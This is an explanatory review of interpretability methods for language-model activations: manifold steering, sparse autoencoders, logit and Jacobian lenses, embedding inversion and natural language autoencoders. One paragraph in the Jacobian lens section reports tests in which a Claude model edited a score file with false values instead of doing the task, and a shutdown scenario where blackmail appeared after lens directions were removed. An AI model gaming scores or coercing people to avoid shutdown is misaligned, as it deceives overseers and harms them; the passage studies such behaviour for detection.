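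The theorem restores part of the idea that distance has meaning. If short distances reflect a concept, so do long distances measured along the curve. But the theorem assumes that short distances reflect the concept, and this has to hold for one feature in isolation. The cosine between two whole text embeddings mixes many features, and the theorem doesn't separate them. Modell and colleagues had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components (the directions with the most variance) before simple distances fitted, and they found further structure in the components they left out. One false link across a bend can also ruin the estimated distances.

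### Steering along the curve

If activations lie on a curve, steering them in a straight line takes them through regions they never normally occupy. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along the curve with steering in a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps along each route and recorded the output probabilities.

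Along the curve from Monday to Friday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. On the straight route, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went to words that aren't days at all. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's ordinary ones (lower is better):

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
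|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage is expected, because the curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, where we would expect the model to output "Tuesday". A reverse experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues is less open to this objection. They searched, without using the curve, for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting path was closer to the curve than a straight line was. For weekdays, the agreement (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

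The researchers got similar results with words that a prompt had arranged in a grid or a cylinder, and with a small video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. Halfway along the straight route, the video model's images showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while along the curve the car moved smoothly uphill. In all these cases, the researchers knew the order of the values in advance. Nobody has such an order for concepts like flattery or refusal, the ones developers most want to control.

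### A map of the night sky

Curved representations can also have more than one dimension. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested whether seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters represent the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the sky. They used prompts about what is near an object, such as "the closest constellation to X is", without mentioning coordinates. To predict each object's position, they fitted a linear map from the activations' top eight principal components to points on a sphere, using only the other objects.

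In six of the seven models, the best layers explained 65% to 85% of the variance in the stars' positions, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map is rough. The map is probably not flat, because a flat map has to cut the sky somewhere, which puts neighbouring stars at opposite edges, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no trace of such a cut.

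The map depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. With general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", it disappeared from the top eight components. Its purpose is unclear, since models asked directly for celestial coordinates can give them far more accurately than the map encodes them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't test whether changing the activations affects the output, so the sphere may play no causal role in what the model outputs.

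### Is the weekday circle a ring or seven points?

A smooth curve through seven points looks continuous even if nothing lies between them. Suppose the seven weekday vectors have length 1, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.3, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0. Plotting the vectors along the two directions with the most variance places them on a perfect circle, because the similarities form a cycle. Training text could easily produce such a pattern, since "Monday" occurs near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days, as Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out.

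Engels and colleagues found some evidence that positions between days have meaning. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found they were small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

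They then tested whether the shifts affect the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The prediction moved by one to two hours when they made a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

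Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved activations from one day straight towards the centre of the circle, not around it towards the other day. This is evidence against the idea that the space between two days represents uncertainty about which one is right. Averages can be misleading here because if half the activations are near Monday and half near Tuesday, their average is between the two, where there may be no activations.

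Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering experiment at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw may therefore result from steering close to the output, where little processing remains and a small change in the activation causes a small change in the probabilities.

The step-like response is not conclusive by itself, because the output scores for the day names account for a good part of it, as Gupta and colleagues found, and because the fitted curve may take the wrong route between days. The results on time and uncertainty are more convincing because they start from real prompts. The earlier intervention results for the seven days still stand, but the newer findings undermine any claim that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday has a meaning.

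They also limit what we can conclude about weekdays from Modell's theorem, because a set of seven separate values has no continuous paths to measure. Character counts are also whole numbers, but there are 150 of them, and probes for the count in Haiku are typically off by about five characters. Neighbouring counts must therefore overlap, so activations are much more likely to fill the whole curve. Gupta and colleagues have not yet run their tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

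## Can a vector be split into a few readable parts?

A researcher has to name a concept before using a probe, but not before using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns a large set of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to name it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

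An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list z of strengths, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z gives how much of that direction to add. An entry and its direction together make up a latent. Many papers also call latents "features", but the main dispute about SAEs is whether latents match features that the model itself represents.

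Training minimises this loss, averaged over millions of activations:

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second favours using few latents. The second term also shrinks the strengths of the latents that stay active, so the reconstruction comes out too small. A Top-K SAE avoids this by dropping the second term and instead keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

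Here is an invented example with two dimensions and three latents. The directions are "dog" (1, 0), "French" (0, 1) and "French bulldog" (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (2, 1). Suppose the encoder uses the same vectors as weights, with a bias of −2.5 for the bulldog latent and 0 for the others. The strengths are then 2 for "dog", 1 for "French" and ReLU(2.2 − 2.5) = 0 for "French bulldog". A different encoder could turn on only the bulldog latent:

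| Parts | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × dog + 1 × French | (2, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| 2.2 × French bulldog | (1.76, 1.32) | 0.16 | 2.2 |

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.30 for two parts and 0.38 for one, so training favours two. With λ = 0.3, the losses are 0.90 and 0.82, so training favours one. A Top-K SAE with k = 1 would also do best with the bulldog latent. How the same vector is split therefore depends on a setting the researcher chose.

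Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. Between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time.

### How latents get their labels

Labeling 73,728 latents by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models to do it. Korznikov's team showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a latent most strongly and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and had to predict which ones did. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

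This test is fairly easy to pass. If a latent responds only to Paris, the label "cities" will still score well, because few random passages mention any city. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore recommends testing labels on near misses, such as passages about Rome, and checking that a label doesn't fit other latents equally well.

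### Readable vectors for search and data analysis

SAEs also work on text embeddings. A multilingual search engine may rank a document highly because it is in the same language as the query. Lamsiyah and colleagues' method, LangSAE, removes language-related latents from multilingual-e5 embeddings so that similarity depends more on meaning.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead build readable document vectors from a language model's activations. They run a document through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, apply an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 50, and record each latent's highest activation on any token. Every coordinate of the resulting vector has a label, such as "mentions of dogs". The documents can come from any source, because Llama only processes them and doesn't generate them.

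To compare two collections, they calculate the share of documents in each that activate a given latent, then subtract one share from the other. They tested this on film descriptions with known genres and on answers written in known tones. The top five latents matched the true difference with an average score of 0.75 for the films and 0.8 for the answers, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. When they compared answers from xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other models, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. Finding such differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much, partly because a language model has to reread the texts for every comparison.

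Jiang and colleagues also used the vectors to find odd combinations. They hid 10 texts with an unusual pairing, such as Croatian with lots of emoji, among 990 ordinary ones. They then searched for latents that often occurred together but had unrelated labels, and found the planted pairings. A language model that read the same texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. The method also found maths prompts in the training data of the model Tulu-3 that used a special format and led the model to write "I hope it is correct".

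With SAE vectors, users can keep only the latents about tone, for instance, and cluster or search documents by tone alone, which is harder with ordinary embeddings. In searches for such properties, the SAE vectors matched or beat the alternatives.

These uses only require the latents to respond to the right texts, which Jiang and colleagues checked by relabelling the top latents and having a language model verify the differences. A claim about how Llama works, such as that it computes with these latents, needs stronger evidence.

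### Why latents split and absorb one another

Larger SAEs often replace one general latent with several narrow ones, which is called splitting. The narrow latents may correspond to finer concepts in the model, but splitting can also lower the loss when there are no finer concepts to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from just two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A random set of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best possible pair for every penalty weight up to about 7.

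Some concepts need several latents because a single ReLU latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary. If a model stored ages along a straight line, one latent could pick out "over 12" but not "13 to 19", which needs a second boundary. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, one ReLU latent can separate a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can divide all its examples from everything else.

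Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "short". The activation is then (1, 0) for "sun" and (1, 1) for "short". Two SAEs can reconstruct both perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed latent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active on "sun" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Active on "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" only |
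| Sum of strengths on "short" | 2 | 1 |

The absorbed version has the lower loss, so training can favour a "starts with S" latent that is silent on "short".

The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. Shi and colleagues reported that a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", but a latent for that particular word did. Removing the latent for "short" lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, compared with other letters, by more than 6. Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, though these figures come only from spelling tasks.

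An inactive latent therefore doesn't prove that the property is absent. The standard label test rarely detects such misses, because it takes its positive examples from passages where the latent is active. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that more training data doesn't reliably help. Very small SAEs have the opposite fault, called hedging, in which one latent merges features that often occur together.

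### Readable latents from random networks

If an SAE finds what a model has learned, it should find much less in an untrained model. Shi and colleagues report this comparison for a small transformer trained on records of chess games, where researchers know the true state of the board. SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on a randomly initialised one for how well individual latents identify facts about the board. For rebuilding whole boards from the latents, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

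The label test doesn't reliably separate trained models from random ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs got similar average label scores on trained and random language models in several settings. A random transformer still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find latents for particular words in it. A good label score therefore shows that a latent responds consistently to something, but not that the model learned it.

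Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version they froze the encoder at its random starting values, and in another the decoder. In a third, the decoder's directions could move during training, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of where they began. They trained the remaining parts normally. These are the paper's headline comparisons for Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
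|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still continue "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The "random" SAEs that came closest could still learn a lot, because their directions could turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8). A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions. With a completely frozen encoder or decoder, the reconstructed variance fell to 0.60 or 0.58, and the fact-editing score fell to about 0.6. But the frozen decoder matched the trained one at classifying texts in one setting, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands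 of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the right answer by chance.

Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from frozen ones. Shi and colleagues point to a task in which GPT-2 must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Editing a few latents controlled GPT-2's answer much better when the decoder was trained than when it was random and frozen.

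Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features. They created artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but a Top-K SAE recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. When all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

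### Do SAEs do better than simple probes?

SAE latents usually don't improve detection of a concept that researchers can name in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary linear probes on 113 datasets. They included conditions that should favour SAEs, with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs won on some datasets but lost on average in every condition. Newer designs haven't changed this result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats older SAEs on a smaller benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

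The gap remains even on artificial data built so that every feature is a direction. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes detected features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

SAEs also did worse at controlling the language of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the equivalent method with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

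A probe, however, needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to find differences nobody had listed, which a probe can't do. These negative results are therefore evidence against using SAEs as detectors more than against using them for exploration.

### Do different runs find the same latents?

One way to test whether an SAE's latents are real is to train it again from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained this way on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Small SAEs can be much more consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five runs with only 15 latents each matched 93.3% of the time.

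Agreement between SAEs also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though the SAE with the least data reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. They counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Many latents came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. On average, a latent came back in about 75% of runs. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction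 or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their rarity.

Together, the unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in each run, although their individual directions differed. For example, if one run produces the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another produces (1, 1, 1)/√3, the new direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the old ones. It therefore counts as new, even though it lies entirely in the space they span.

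This reply is weaker than it may seem, because the unstable latents' subspace had an effective size of 59% to 65% of all the dimensions, and a random subspace that large would contain about 60% of any vector's squared length by chance. The closeness between runs is still good evidence that unstable latents aren't pure noise, but a subspace with hundreds of dimensions isn't a readable part.

Researchers can also predict from a single SAE which latents would reappear if they trained another. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained several SAEs on the small model Pythia-70m. For each latent, they averaged its cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. If you pick one stable and one unstable latent at random, the stable one has the higher average 82% of the time. Using how often each latent is active instead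 identifies the stable one only 61% of the time, and combining six measures raises this to 87%.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose the axes. A latent in such a region might also match a neighbour by accident more easily, so they compared the tokens that activated each matched pair. The typical correlation was 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the pairs were the same latent. Crowding still doesn't show whether the model uses the latent.

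The best case for SAEs comes from text embeddings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every embedding is a sum of a few "atomic" directions. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any smaller set of directions that describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some text. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should still find the most common ones, if it allows a suitable number of active latents.

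This leads to predictions that contradict the usual view of SAEs as unstable. Peng and colleagues tested them on two large embedding models, including Google's Gemini Embedding 2, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents:

- About 70% of the latents in an SAE with roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger SAEs.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis usually shared none and never more than 15%.
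- Some general concepts disappeared as the SAE grew, as in splitting, but came back at larger sizes.

The comparison between text collections is the most convincing because it changes the data as well as the random start. But 41% to 74% of the latents were not shared, and SAEs trained with the same loss might make the same mistakes even on different data.

### Does an SAE capture a curve or cut it up?

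An SAE adds up straight directions, but some concepts seem to lie along curves or circles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent such a shape, or manifold. A small group of latents can together span the space that contains the whole manifold, or separate latents can each cover one stretch of it.

For example, three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can capture the weekday circle, with at most two active at any point. But the latent that points at Monday would be active from Saturday to Wednesday, which makes it hard to label. Tiling might instead use seven latents, one per day. Each is easy to name, but nothing shows that Sunday is next to Monday. The loss tends to favour tiling because only one latent has to be active at a time.

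In practice, SAEs do a mixture of both, using many overlapping latents, some narrow and some broad. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. In artificial data made from known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. Shi and colleagues note that in Llama 3.1 8B, all five kinds of SAE needed far more latents per manifold than the surrounding space has dimensions.

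This would explain several of the earlier problems. There are many equally good ways to tile a curve, so different runs would find different latents. Strengthening a single latent would push an activation off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues try to reassemble the pieces by looking for latents that are active together more or less often than chance predicts. Weekday latents would form such a group because they exclude one another. But tiling can also be accurate. If the weekdays are seven separate points, as Gupta's experiments suggest, one latent per day is a fair description.

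Block-sparse methods build the grouping into the SAE. They divide the latents into blocks of, say, two to eight directions and penalise the length of each block's list of strengths, z_g, instead of the individual strengths:

λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_G|)

Suppose a block of two perpendicular directions covers the weekday circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78). An ordinary penalty adds the absolute values of the two coordinates, which gives 1 for Monday and 1.40 for Sunday, so it is lower for days that lie on the axes. The block penalty is 1 for both days and doesn't change under any rotation within the block, so the method doesn't single out any axes inside the block as the true ones. This fits the finding that spaces recur more reliably than directions.

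The drawback is that the researcher has to choose the block size. Blocks that are too small still cut up a manifold, while large ones can merge unrelated concepts. A person also has to interpret a plane or a larger space instead of a direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that such methods are useful only if the groups match the distinction someone wants to study.

### Do the parts belong to the model or to the method?

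A latent is part of how the model works only if later layers use it. Researchers can test this by changing a latent's strength, but they have to allow for the SAE's own errors. If they replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, they also delete everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding only the change avoids this:

new activation = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of strengths.

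Even latents with a clear label and a real effect often have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and compared how the scores of possible next tokens changed. They used the SAE's reconstruction both with and without the latent to keep reconstruction errors out of the comparison. Few latents changed the scores in the same direction each time. For latents involved in recalling which country a city is in, the changes more often followed a simple pattern, but usually one with several directions. Latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, as expected, since the copied word varies.

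The parts therefore come partly from the model and partly from the method. SAEs get much better results on a trained chess model than on a random one, so they pick up structure that the model has learned. But the SAE's loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity, not how later layers use the vector. Whether "French bulldog" is one part or two, and whether "short" also counts as starting with S, can depend on the sparsity penalty and the number of latents. The strongest candidates for parts that come from the model are latents like the stable ones in GPT-2, which reappear in nearly every run and make the model's predictions clearly worse when removed.

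## Can a vector be translated into ordinary language?

Probes and sparse autoencoders find directions in a vector but don't put them into words. A language model already contains a part that does, the unembedding. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to an activation x from an earlier layer:

lens(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(x))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation step, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words for any layer and position.

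The logit lens works fairly well in late layers, because activations there are already close to their final values. In earlier layers, a model may store a concept along a different direction from the one that outputs the word, and the list becomes hard to interpret. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Because of this training, it tends to list the final answer and miss intermediate steps. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it tends to list "8" and miss "spider".

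### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, bases the map on cause and effect instead. Suppose you change one coordinate of an activation very slightly and measure how much each coordinate of the final activation changes, both at the same position and at later ones. Repeating this for every coordinate gives a table of numbers called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer:

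lens(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jx))

If J left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Suppose instead that the later layers, on average, swap the two coordinates of a two-dimensional activation. The unembedding vectors are (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "table", and the activation is (2, 0.5). The logit lens scores "table" at 2 and "spider" at 0.5. The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (0.5, 2), so it scores "spider" at 2 and "table" at 0.5.

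Averaging the Jacobian picks out directions that make a word more likely across many contexts. In a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects what the model is doing with a concept there. Including later positions also helps, because the model may have already retrieved a word that is unlikely to come next, as it typically has with "basketball" after "Michael Jordan".

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of the lens vectors (one direction per token) could describe any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors in each sum, usually up to 25, and only with positive weights. They call the set of activations that these sums can produce the J-space. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

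### Does the model use the words on the list?

To test whether these words affect the answer, the researchers calculated how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. On 50 factual questions with a hidden intermediate step, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

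Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model appears to use the animal before it has the answer. If the "spider" vector simply contained some "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. The researchers estimated each hidden concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, then split the estimate into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space part at its original value. This is strong evidence that the answers to these questions depend mostly on the small part of the activation that the lens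 can read.

Other tasks bypass it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens also listed no numbers while the model was breaking lines at a fixed width, a task for which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curved representation of the character count. Numbers appeared when the model was asked for the count. The model may therefore have information, and even be using it, when the lens doesn't list it.

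The lens can still reveal things that the output doesn't. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system but edited a score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the false values. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

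The paper compares the J-space to a "global workspace". In the neuroscience theory of that name, information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, see close parallels but point out that the brain sustains its workspace with recurrent activity, which is largely absent from the language model. Researchers at Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies AI consciousness, and Rethink Priorities add that counting active lens vectors may not measure the workspace's capacity, because the lens can miss concepts.

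Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda finds the evidence for a shared working memory convincing but expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, which would make it most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

The lens has trouble with concepts that take several tokens. For example, it can list "black" when the model has inferred "black hole". Averaging the vectors for the two tokens doesn't help, since "hole black" would have the same average. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses the listed tokens as possible first words, lets the model complete them, and runs each candidate phrase through the model to get a vector for it. It then ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the original activation. On 2,400 questions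 and five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with another lens, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. The main difficulty is proposing the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added it to the candidates themselves, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases.

### Recovering the input text

A list of words leaves out how they are related. "Dog", "bit" and "postman" don't show who bit whom. Embedding inversion produces whole sentences, and it works on text embeddings, which have no later layers for a lens to follow. It usually works by repeated guessing:

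1. A language model writes a first guess from the target embedding.
2. The original embedding model embeds the guess.
3. A second language model receives the guess, its embedding and the target embedding, and writes a text that should be closer.
4. The last two steps repeat until the embeddings match or stop getting closer.

In 2023, John Morris and colleagues reported that their system, Vec2Text, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. If such a system can reliably distinguish "The dog bit the postman" from "The postman bit the dog", the embedding must contain information about who bit whom, even if the two vectors are close together. Because text can be recovered this accurately, anyone who stores embeddings of private documents should protect the embeddings as carefully as the documents.

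But recovering the input doesn't explain the vector. The recovered sentence doesn't show which of its properties bring the vector close to others, or where the vector encodes them. Some of the recovered text can also come from the inverter's training on what people usually write, rather than from the vector. A lookup table could even recover the text from a vector that held only a serial number, as in the polynomial search scheme.

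Researchers studying activations already have the prompt, so they usually want to know what the model has added to it. A perfect inversion of the activation at the end of the question about webs would return the question but not "spider", which the model added.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activation, such as "What language is this text in?" The researcher puts the activation where a token embedding normally goes and types the question after it. Developers train oracles on activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the right answer.

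This limits the training to questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) also reports that simple changes of wording shifted its oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle gave a confident but made-up reason for an answer about electronic locks. Such errors are harder to detect because the question itself can suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether an activation represents the user as Russian can reply plausibly without using the activation.

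### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the main subject of that paper, needs no questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of English text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation x in place of a token embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
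- The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one x came from, reads the explanation without seeing x. A learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate x̂.

Training minimises the average squared error, |x − x̂|². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because an error can't be traced directly back through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower errors more likely.

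This loss doesn't require the text to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began without preparatory training, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. They therefore first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the beginnings of texts and described what a language model would need in order to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

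The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

For example, if the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0. The training on summaries reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The explanations also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

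An NLA could in principle copy out the input instead of explaining the vector. The explanations do sometimes quote the input, but the training texts were longer than the explanations' 500-token limit, so a full copy wouldn't fit. An NLA could also encode information in an explanation's wording rather than its meaning. But paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their content.

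### From rabbit to mouse

Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this was a plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation:

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
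2. The reconstructor turned both versions of the explanation into vectors.
3. They subtracted the original's vector from the edited one's to get a direction Δ.
4. They added this direction to the real activation at the line break, scaled by a strength α:

new activation = x + α|x| · Δ/|Δ|

At high enough strength, the edit eliminated "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. But it worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

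The edit contains the word "mouse", so it might just make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also told it that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common, although the edit contained no number. The behaviour was fragile, however, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

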